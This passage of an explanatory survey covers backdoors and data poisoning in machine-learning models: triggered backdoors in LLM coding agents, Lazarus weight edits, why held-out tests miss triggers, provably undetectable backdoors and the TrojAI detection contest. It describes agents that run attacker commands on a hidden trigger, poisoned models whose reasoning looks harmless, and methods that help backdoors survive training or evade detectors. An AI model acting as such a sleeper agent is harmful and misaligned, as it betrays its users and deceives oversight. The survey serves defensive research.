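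Syros and colleagues also tied a backdoor to the program that runs the agent. In the intended program, the trigger worked 62.8% of the time with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger one. In a different program it never worked, so a tester using that program would have found nothing even with the right trigger. In the main attack, the model's written reasoning mentioned the trigger before the command ran, so someone monitoring the reasoning could notice it, though only once the trigger had appeared. Syros and colleagues also cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

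### Later training that does remove backdoors

Training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. For example, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a more deliberate remedy on an 8-billion-parameter agent that handled simulated files, email and banking. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they plant a second backdoor with a known trigger. They then train the agent to behave normally when the known trigger appears, in the hope that this removes the unknown backdoor too.

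In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action instead. The further training removed most of what remained. In 35 of 40 detailed runs, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5%.

Attackers can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. When the agent had two to four, adding a new one erased each of the originals only about 36% of the time. Training against the new one still brought the originals' success rates below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. The remedy modestly reduced ordinary performance, by about 4 percentage points when the researchers trained the agent simply to carry on with the user's task.

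These results are encouraging, but they come from one model and from backdoors planted during fine-tuning. Signs of the original trigger also remained in the model's internal activity after the harmful behaviour had gone, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could use them to restore that behaviour. An attacker who expects such a defence can use the method in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), which refines a backdoor so that it better survives later training. The paper concludes that the attacker's training method can affect how much of the backdoor remains.

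### Routes into post-training, and real attacks

Developers usually select their post-training data privately, but it can still come from outside sources. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) examines three ways to attack agents: an attacker might poison the recorded tasks used for fine-tuning, supply a base model that already has a backdoor, or tamper with the environment in which the developer records new tasks. The last method poisons the data without editing the dataset directly. Automatic safety filters did not help with directly poisoned data, because they rejected malicious and harmless recordings at similar rates.

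Microsoft's security researchers warned about these attacks in November 2026 in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Three of the researchers also worked on the experiments by Syros and colleagues.

Two days earlier, Microsoft had published a related method called Lazarus, which needs no poisoned data. An attacker with access to a model's stored weights edits fewer than ten of its rarely active neurons. The edited agent passes standard safety tests until a trigger appears, which could be as ordinary as a change of date. NIST would class this as model poisoning. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, and Kobie (2026), *Microsoft says small tweaks to model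 weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

There seems to be no well-documented case of anyone using poisoned training data to plant a backdoor in a deployed coding agent. Syros and colleagues kept their agents in isolated test environments and did not release the models. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because users would have little reason to look for a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared.

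## Why a held-out test does not reveal a backdoor

Road-sign networks, language models and coding agents with backdoors often scored about as well on ordinary tests as models without them. The attackers did not have to tamper with the tests, because an accuracy test measures only how often a model is right on the test's inputs.

### How much a backdoor can change the accuracy

Suppose a clean model and a poisoned model give the same answer to every input that lacks the trigger, while the poisoned one may do anything when the trigger is present. Let q be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. For each model,

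accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the trigger + q × accuracy with the trigger

The first part of the sum is the same for both models, and the second part lies between 0 and q. Their accuracies can therefore differ by at most q:

|accuracy of clean model − accuracy of poisoned model| ≤ q

If no test input contains the trigger, q is 0 and the two models get the same score, however often the backdoor works. Similarly, the focused attack on the phishing filter could add at most 4 false positives because only 4 legitimate test messages contained the targeted words.

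Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in 1 of 200,000 inputs and the developer tests the model on 10,000. The probability that the test contains the trigger at all is

1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^10,000 ≈ 4.9%

Even then, there will probably be only one such input, and one extra error lowers the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much the score varies by chance from one test sample to another, is much larger. For a model with 98% accuracy it is

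√(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14 points

A larger test helps little. If the trigger appears in 1 in 200,000 inputs, the developer would need about 600,000 examples for a 95% chance of including it even once. On average, the backdoor would lower the accuracy by at most 0.0005 percentage points, and the test would need about 3 billion labelled examples for that drop to be twice the standard error. An attacker can also choose a rarer trigger.

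Real poisoned models rarely match clean ones exactly on inputs without the trigger. If the two models also disagree on trigger-free inputs that make up a share r of the test set, their accuracies can differ by up to q + r. Such disagreements are how the bomb trigger could lower a road-sign network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs by 12 points. The size of these side effects is a weak predictor of how often the trigger works.

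A developer who had a clean copy of the model could compare its answers with the suspect model's one by one, which is more sensitive than comparing their accuracies. But two training runs on clean data also produce models that disagree on some inputs, so the developer would have to work out which disagreements pointed to a backdoor.

### Other scores count the same answers

A confusion matrix sorts the test answers by true and predicted label but adds no new inputs. Two models that give the same answers on the test set have the same confusion matrix, and so the same false positive rate and per-class accuracy. The AUC uses a model's numerical scores instead of its final answers, but it too covers only the inputs in the test.

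*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared a backdoor with a cruder attack that gives false labels to random training pictures. The experiment used 8,000 training pictures and 2,000 test pictures from each of two collections, MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes. The trigger was a white square of 3 × 3 pixels. The experiment tested three classifiers. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) add up weighted pixel values, while a random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees. The table gives percentages for a poisoning rate of 20%.

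| Data and classifier | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, false labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1 | 83.0 | 89.8 | 98.8 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0 | 79.1 | 82.9 | 99.6 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 98.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7 | 70.7 | 73.4 | 99.4 |
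| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 100.0 |

The false labels clearly lowered the accuracy of the two linear classifiers. The backdoor lowered accuracy much less, although it worked almost every time. With 2,000 test pictures, the standard error is between 0.5 and 1 point, so the only drop from the backdoor that is clearly larger than chance is the SVM's 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoor still worked at least 96.7% of the time.

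The random forest's accuracy hardly fell under either attack, even with a fifth of the training labels wrong. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that the training labels are correct, even when there is no backdoor.

Khan and Abusaqer also calculated the macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for all classes. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the model identifies with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. For the backdoored models in the table, the macro-F1 fell by almost exactly as much as the accuracy did.

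Accuracy on individual classes can expose damage that overall accuracy hides. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied methods for removing a backdoor from a finished model. In one case, a repair on CIFAR-100 cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions.

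Averaging hides such a loss in two ways. If one of 100 equally common classes loses 25 points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points. If another class gains 25 points at the same time, overall accuracy does not change. Each class's accuracy is therefore worth checking, but the per-class scores in Song and colleagues' example still came from clean pictures. The researchers also had to test the model with the trigger to learn that the backdoor had stopped working.

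### A test set with the same misleading feature

A test can fail because the trigger is missing, but it can also fail when the test set contains the misleading feature and that feature is linked to the label in the same way as in training.

A classifier could look only for a certain mark and answer "positive" whenever it finds one. If the mark appears on 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones, the classifier classifies 90% of each class correctly, so its accuracy is 90% even if one class is much more common. At another hospital, or on another website, the mark may be unrelated to the label. If so, and the two classes are equally common, accuracy falls to 50%, however often the mark appears. The pneumonia networks that recognised hospitals were a milder case, because they had probably learned something about the disease as well.

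*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) reports an extreme case in a popular dataset for training fake-news detectors. All 21,417 genuine articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from other publishers. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that looked only for that word would classify about 99.6% of the articles correctly without checking whether they were true.

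The dataset had other faults. The genuine and fake articles had entirely different subject headings, so a classifier that saw only the heading got a perfect score. The dataset also contained many duplicates. When Verma split it at random without removing them, 19.4% of the test articles had exact copies in the training set.

A held-out test correctly estimates the classifier's performance on more articles from this collection, but the result is not an estimate of how well the classifier recognises false news.

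### A test set drawn from poisoned data

If a developer sets aside part of a poisoned dataset for testing, the test set will contain poisoned examples too. These examples include the trigger, but their labels are false, so the test counts the attacker's answer as correct.

Suppose 500 of 50,000 collected pictures contain a trigger and a false label. If the developer picks 10,000 of them at random for testing, about 100 will be poisoned. The table compares a clean model with a backdoored one. Both are 98% accurate on clean pictures, and the backdoor works 95% of the time.

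| Model | Clean pictures counted as right (of 9,900) | Poisoned pictures counted as right (of 100) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,702 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Backdoored | 9,702 | 95 | 98.0% |

The gap is about seven times the standard error, so it would be easy to notice, but the backdoored model scores higher. A developer who removed the poison from the training data and retrained the model would see its score fall by almost a point, and might conclude that cleaning the data had been a mistake.

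With clean-label poisoning, by contrast, the triggered test pictures all belong to the attacker's chosen class and have correct labels, so a backdoored model classifies them correctly. The test set contains no triggered pictures from other classes, so it does not reveal the backdoor.

The remedy for false labels is a test set that trustworthy people have checked. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) assumes a defender has 250 examples that are certain to be clean. A set that small gives only a rough estimate of accuracy, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points for a model that is 98% accurate. It can also be hard to keep clean, and Han and colleagues reported that defences relying on such a set can fail when less than 1% of it is poisoned.

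Choosing the clean examples automatically does not solve the problem. Han and colleagues describe a comparison of five criteria for picking clean pictures out of poisoned CIFAR-10 data. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

### The spare capacity a backdoor needs

The bound on accuracy assumes that a model can learn the attacker's rule without changing its answers to ordinary inputs. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows when this is possible.

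Manoj and Blum consider a problem with two classes, where some rule available to the learner labels all ordinary data correctly. Training picks whichever available rule makes the fewest errors on the training data. They define the problem's memorization capacity as the largest number k of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the available rules can label in every possible combination, with one label per set, while still agreeing with the correct rule on ordinary data with probability 1.

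They proved that a backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that an attacker can create by adding a trigger. If it is 0, no attack can meet their definition of success.

For example, if a classifier adds up weighted pixel values and a corner pixel is dark, with a value of 0, in every ordinary picture, that pixel's weight has no effect on how those pictures are classified. Training can set the weight to whatever fits the poisoned examples. More generally, if the inputs have d dimensions and ordinary data vary in only s of them, the memorization capacity is at least d − s. If d is large enough compared with s, a random pattern of changes will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker may not need to know which dimensions are unused.

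The proof also says how many poisoned examples are enough. The number grows in proportion to

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, a measure of the learner's flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the learner has a rule matching every possible assignment of labels. The amount of clean data does not appear in the expression. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, although language models do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

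Manoj and Blum also describe a problem that cannot be backdoored in their sense. In two dimensions, the points are spread over a whole disc, and a straight line through the centre separates the two classes. The learner can only choose lines through the centre. Turning the line even slightly puts a thin wedge of ordinary points on the wrong side, so changing the label of any region causes errors on ordinary data, and the capacity is therefore 0.

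In a case like this, a held-out test could in principle detect an attack, because any backdoor would reduce accuracy. But the reduction might be very small, and the test would then have to be very large to detect it.

A model can have a backdoor even when the data cover every possible input. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches back and forth four times across that range. A learner that can use up to ten switches has six left over. Giving a single point the wrong label takes two switches, so the learner can memorise three such points. Any single point has probability 0 in ordinary data, so these errors do not affect accuracy.

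Large neural networks can memorise training examples with random labels, which suggests that they have plenty of spare capacity. Manoj and Blum did not measure the spare capacity of such networks.

One proposed warning sign does not depend on test accuracy. A developer who knows the kinds of harmless change an attacker might make can try to train the model to give the right label under all of them. If the data contain enough poison, this becomes impossible, because the same triggered picture should have the true label according to the clean examples and the false label according to the poisoned ones. The training loss then stays high. In trials on MNIST, it rose with the share of poisoned data. The method fails if the trigger is a kind of change that the developer did not consider.

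### A backdoor from one training example

A single poisoned example can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for linear models and, under further conditions, for a common kind of neural network with very wide layers. The attacker does not need to see any of the clean data, but must know:

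- the largest size that an input can have
- the number of training examples
- the learning algorithm and its settings
- the type of model and the range of its outputs

For neural networks, the attacker must also know how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example. For linear models that predict a number instead of a class, the proof assumes the attacker can query the finished model.

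The attack works because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to most other directions. The attacker places the poisoned example far along such a direction and gives it the label they want. Clean examples have very little influence in that direction, so training fits the poisoned one. The attacker can later trigger the backdoor by moving an input along the same direction.

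If clean data do not vary at all in that direction, the poisoned linear model's score splits into two parts:

score(x) = (clean weights) · x + (trigger weights) · x

The second part is 0 for every clean input, so on these inputs the poisoned model gives exactly the same answers as a model trained without the poisoned example. No clean test of any size can tell them apart. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding an input value that was always 0 in the clean data. On 100 test examples, the two models' outputs were identical to two decimal places.

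If clean data do vary in that direction, the poison can cause a few extra errors. In experiments on seven datasets, the backdoor in the classification tasks worked on every test input containing the trigger, and accuracy on clean data fell modestly, if at all.

The attack would often be easy to detect by other means, because the poisoned example or the trigger may be unusually large. For CIFAR-10, the trigger was about four times as large as the largest ordinary picture, measured by the combined size of the pixel values. A check that pixel values were within the normal range would probably catch it. Peinemann and colleagues say they did not study whether the attack can avoid such checks. Their result is about how little poison is needed, so it is not evidence that real systems are easy to attack with one example.

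### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that if an attacker controls the whole training process, a developer may have no hope of finding a backdoor, even by trying many more inputs than an ordinary test contains. Their attacker builds the backdoor directly into the model rather than poisoning data.

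"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. The firm then secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the classifier always approves the loan.

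Their simplest version hides a checksum in the classifier. The classifier calculates n yes-or-no values from the details of each application and compares them with a secret list. If all n match, it gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer. The chance that a given application matches a randomly chosen list is 2^−n. With n = 100, that is about 1 in 10^30, so even a test with a billion applications has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of including a match. In the accuracy bound, q is therefore practically 0.

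Someone who read the classifier's weights could find the secret list and use the backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not create one. The backdoored classifier contains only the public key:

- if the application contains a valid signature, give the answer the firm wants
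- otherwise, give the honest classifier's answer

Anyone without the secret key who found an application on which the backdoored and honest classifiers differed would have forged a valid signature. A program that could do this efficiently would therefore break the signature scheme. "Efficiently" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, which rules out trying every possible input.

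The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The signature scheme also stops other people from copying the attack, because someone who sees many signed applications still cannot produce a new one.

This result applies to black-box tests, in which the bank can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the model. Someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, just as the customer in the BadNets study would have noticed extra parts.

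Goldwasser and colleagues also found backdoors that remain hidden from someone who can see all the weights and the training data. These work for certain networks with one hidden layer, where that layer's weights are random and stay fixed during training. The firm follows the agreed procedure but draws the random weights from a subtly different distribution. For one type of these networks, no efficient program can detect the difference if certain lattice problems, which are mathematical problems about grids of points, are as hard as cryptographers believe. The result for another type depends on a similar assumption.

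*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this proof does not cover ordinary pretrained models, because nobody has a formula for how their weights are distributed. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks. It reports that defences based on inspecting the weights did not work against the backdoor, but does not prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

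*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some deep networks can be given a backdoor that lets the trainer change an input greatly while barely changing the output. The proof requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that do not magnify or shrink differences too much. Clean and backdoored models come from nearly the same distribution, so no test can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs. If the distributions differ by at most ε, a training method that gives 99% accuracy will still give at least 99% − ε with the backdoor.

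These theorems show only that some backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that attacks based on data poisoning probably don't meet their standard for undetectability, because existing methods can find statistical traces of the poisoning. The theorems matter most to a customer who has to trust the firm that trains the model.

Besides testing the model, such a customer could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the firm ran the agreed training procedure. But this takes a lot of computation and doesn't help if the firm also designs the procedure. The customer could also average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, which stops the backdoor if the alterations are larger than the attacker's change. However, an attacker who knows about this defence can use a larger change, and larger alterations make the model less accurate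 on ordinary inputs.

### Separate scores for subgroups

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular spurious feature can split the test set by whether each example has that feature. The table shows this split for the classifier that outputs "positive" whenever the mark is present, using 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples.

| True label | Mark | Examples | Classified correctly |
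|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Present | 900 | 100% |
| Positive | Absent | 100 | 0% |
| Negative | Present | 100 | 0% |
| Negative | Absent | 900 | 100% |

The overall accuracy is 90%, but the fault is obvious in the table. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image backgrounds, rare words and people's gender or race among the features that can produce high average accuracy but very low accuracy in some groups.

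The split requires someone to record which examples have the feature. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that identifying the spurious features a model has learned remains hard without such group labels. The groups must also contain enough examples. In the fake-news data, only about 9 of the 23,481 fake articles mentioned Reuters, so a random tenth of the data would contain about one.

Subgroup scores cannot reveal a backdoor if no example in the test set contains the trigger. If the test set comes from poisoned data, it does contain triggered examples, but their false labels make the model look accurate. Someone would have to look at the examples and notice that the labels were wrong.

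### Test data from another source

New data can expose a spurious feature if the feature's link to the label is different in that data. Verma tested three fake-news detectors on LIAR, an independent collection of short political claims rated by fact-checkers. The detectors' AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, little better than guessing, and none was more useful than always choosing the more common label. The change from full articles to short claims may explain part of the drop, but the original test scores were still a very poor guide to performance on LIAR.

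Verma also split the original collection so that the training and test articles had different subjects. A simple linear model's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Much of this drop came from a difference in the proportions of genuine and fake articles, and correcting for it raised the F1 to 0.94. DistilBERT, a larger language model, did better than the linear model on the ordinary test, but its F1 fell to 0.69 on the new split after the same correction. DistilBERT seems to have relied even more heavily on misleading features than the linear model did.

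Test data from a new source can also share the original data's faults. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer a question by picking words out of a text. Many such models take shortcuts, such as choosing words close to those in the question. The paper measured this by splitting the test questions into those a shortcut could solve and those it could not, then comparing the models' accuracy on the two groups.

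The researchers ranked the models by how little they relied on shortcuts, then compared that ranking with rankings by accuracy on each of several datasets. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. For accuracy on held-out questions from the original dataset, SQuAD, the agreement was 0.70. It was far lower for two of the five outside datasets, at 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. A developer who used either of these two to choose the most robust model could make a worse choice than with the ordinary held-out test.

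One reason is that the datasets contain many of the same shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on them almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. Yet accuracy on TriviaQA was among the best predictors of which models avoided shortcuts, so it is hard to predict a dataset's usefulness as a test from its faults.

Independent test data with correct labels also help when the original test set contains poison, because the attacker's answers no longer count as correct. But the new data probably don't contain the trigger, so the score measures only the model's accuracy on clean inputs and still doesn't reveal the backdoor.

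### Adding or removing a suspected feature

A more direct test is to change one feature of an input and see whether the model's answer changes. Winkler and colleagues did this when they photographed the same moles with and without ink. This test works for spurious features and for triggers, even if the original test set contains neither, but the tester has to know what to change.

A model may have relied on a feature even if a new model trained without that feature scores almost as well. Verma deleted the agency's name, the subject headings and the duplicate articles, then retrained the linear model. Its F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981, and was still 0.926 even after Verma deleted the 1,000 most influential words. The original model may still have used the agency's name, because the publishers' writing styles differed in so many small ways that the new model could identify the source without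 it.

Researchers measure the attack success rate by deliberately adding the feature that triggers the backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer put the white square on test pictures from every class except the attacker's chosen one, and counted how many the model assigned to that class. They left that class out because its pictures should be assigned to it even without the square. Researchers can easily measure this because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a developer who receives a suspicious model does not know what feature to add.

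Trying every possible trigger is practical only in very simple cases. A 3 × 3 square of black and white pixels has 512 possible patterns and fits in 676 positions on an MNIST picture, which gives about 346,000 candidates, few enough for a computer to test them all. A 5 × 5 square gives about 19 billion. If each pixel can have any of 256 shades of grey, even the 3 × 3 square has about 5 × 10^21 patterns, so a defender needs trigger inversion or some other method that narrows the search.

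## Searching for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can look for traces of it in the training data, the model's weights, or the model's responses to altered inputs. Each search depends on a different assumption about what a backdoor looks like.

### Unusual examples in the training data

A developer who still has the training data can look for examples that a trained network represents in an unusual way. In 2018 Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry proposed a method for this called spectral signatures. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, then does the following for each label:

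1. Run every example with that label through the network and record its features f(x).
2. Calculate the average μ of these features and subtract it from each example's features.
3. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((f(x) − μ) · v)².
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores. If at most a share ε of the examples may be poisoned, delete 1.5 × ε of them to allow for mistakes.

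The developer then trains a new network on what is left.

The method works when the poison itself creates the direction of greatest variation. Suppose clean examples have a variance of σ² along some direction, and the trigger moves the poisoned ones a distance d along it. The total variance in that direction is

σ² + ε × (1 − ε) × d²

With σ = 1, d = 10 and 5% of the examples poisoned, the variance is 5.75, so the direction will probably stand out. A poisoned example then scores about 91 on average and a clean one about 1.3. If only 0.5% are poisoned, the variance is 1.5. Ordinary differences, such as those between large and small birds, could easily produce more variance than that, in which case the developer would delete harmless pictures instead.

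The spectral signatures method relies on poisoned examples forming a distinct group, and Khaddaj and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can prevent this. The poisoned examples must also make up a large enough share of all the examples with their label, so the method can miss very small amounts of poison.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

Someone who buys or downloads a finished model usually has no training data to inspect. IARPA's TrojAI programme, announced in February 2019, concentrated on this situation. Work began in 2020. Four teams of universities and companies built detectors that took a model as input and returned the probability that it had a backdoor. An extension in 2022 added research on removing backdoors.

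NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the contest, about half of them with backdoors, according to Reese and colleagues. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. In each round, teams received labelled models to develop their detectors on. Later rounds provided fewer of these, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored. NIST kept a test set secret, and in most rounds a holdout set too. Teams submitted their software, NIST ran it offline on the hidden models, and the scores went on a public leaderboard.

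The evaluators had to make sure the teams were detecting backdoors and not just bad models. A clean model that often mistakes one class for another can look as if it has a backdoor, and so can one that is easy to fool with adversarial examples. The evaluators therefore trained the models to be accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples. They also required the planted triggers to work reliably. In one language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time.

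The first scoring rule was cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score so much that teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities. In the round on PDF malware, one team submitted a detector that gave only two different probabilities. It had the lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, although another of the team's detectors separated clean from backdoored models better, with an AUC of 0.992 versus 0.958. NIST later made AUC the main measure.

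### Statistical traces in the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running it on any input. A team from the International Computer Science Institute calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average weight and the spread. It also calculated singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. It then trained an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones using these statistics. Checking all the models in the PDF malware round took about ten minutes.

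Another method classified the models by their weights. Many of the models had started as copies of a public network, so the researchers subtracted that network's weights to isolate the changes from later training. They then selected the 1,000 most informative weights and fitted a linear classifier to them.

This works less well on models trained from random starting weights. The neurons in a layer can be in any order without affecting the model's answers, so the weight at a given position can have different roles in two models. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes the effect of the ordering. For one set of digit classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But for models that started from a public network, it discarded useful information and lowered the AUC, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80.

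A third team looked only at the network's last layer. If a trigger makes a network give the same answer for any picture, that layer has to map a very wide range of features to one class. The weights for that class therefore tend to have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect.

Most weight analysis relies on the defender having many labelled models built much like the suspect one, and on backdoors leaving a consistent mark in the weights. A trigger that requires only small weight changes, spread over many layers, may not stand out from the normal differences between models. Such changes are easier to hide in larger networks. In tests that held the data and type of trigger constant, detection became less accurate as models grew, although the researchers caution that differences in model design also affected the results.

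### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give one answer almost everywhere. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and co-workers published in 2019. It describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the trigger to a picture x gives

A(x) = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

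Where m is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each label t, the defender takes some clean pictures and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average loss(t, f(A(x))) + λ × (sum of the values in m)

The first term is small if the model classifies nearly all the altered pictures as t, and the second is small if the trigger covers few pixels. λ sets the balance between them. Making a clean model label every picture "bird" should require a large change, but if the model has a backdoor with "bird" as its target, a change about the size of the planted trigger is enough.

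The defender now has one mask size per label and checks whether any is unusually small. The rule uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) comparable to a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, the masks for ten labels might have sizes of 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 70 and 74. The median is 60.5 and the MAD is 5.5, so the label with size 12 has an index of 5.9 and gets flagged. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.0.

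Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, looks the same on every picture, and leads to only one or a few labels. A filter that changes the colours of the whole picture breaks the first assumption. A trigger that works only on stop signs may not show up in a search over all kinds of sign. The "all-to-all" backdoor in the BadNets experiment, which turned each digit into the next one up, has no single target label for the search to find. Several triggers with the same target can also cause difficulty, according to Reese and colleagues. One TrojAI team designed an attack, GRASP, that evaded searches of this kind by changing how the model responds to inputs close to the triggered ones.

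The search is also slow, because it has to consider every label, and sometimes every pair of labels. K-Arm works on whichever label currently looks most promising, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors need even more searching, because each picture contains many boxes. Existing scanners took 50 hours on average for one detector, when the contest allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by first picking the most likely pairs of classes and considering only patches with straight edges.

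A search for a trigger in text can't change a word slightly, the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. A method called PICCOLO therefore replaces each word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words it finds, without trying to recover the exact trigger phrase. On 3,839 models, its AUC was around 0.9.

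### Scores by round

The table gives the best AUC that the teams' own chapters list for each approach. A dash means that they list no score.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related searches |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 (four rounds) | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Text tasks, 2021 (four rounds) | – | 0.92–0.95 |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
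| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

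Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. The table supports this only in part. Weight analysis did better in one image round and about as well in several others, but it fell clearly behind in the January 2022 text round and on the February 2023 object detectors, which came from several designs and datasets. The last column also includes methods that don't reconstruct a trigger, such as the winning method for the game-playing agents, which measured how strongly each part of the scene influenced the agent's choices.

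In each of the first 11 rounds, the evaluators combined the best submission from every team. The combination had a lower (better) cross-entropy than the best single detector in all but one round. Some methods apparently detect backdoors that others miss.

### Detectors that fail on unfamiliar models

A detector that does well in one round may have adapted to that round's models. The evaluators tested this on three early rounds of image classifiers by running each round's detectors on the models from the other two. Many detectors that did well on their own round did poorly on the others, though one team's submissions transferred better with each round. The test didn't cover transfer between domains. Detectors for images can't run on text models, and the teams had to do considerable work to adapt even a successful idea to a new domain.

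The evaluators also found that many detectors scored better on the released training models than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. The detectors did not score noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had probably not learned much about the test set through repeated submissions.

All this makes an AUC of 0.95 less useful to a company with one suspicious model. NIST built the models used to measure that score by a known procedure, with known kinds of trigger, and put backdoors in half of them. If only 1 in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of clean models will raise about 110 false alarms for each backdoor it finds. Reese and colleagues report that tests of TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. That is mildly reassuring,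 but the detectors may miss backdoors made by methods that differ from NIST's.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker who needs only one success can use a trigger that rarely works. The evaluators therefore tested the detectors on models that NIST had left out of the contest because their triggers were too unreliable.

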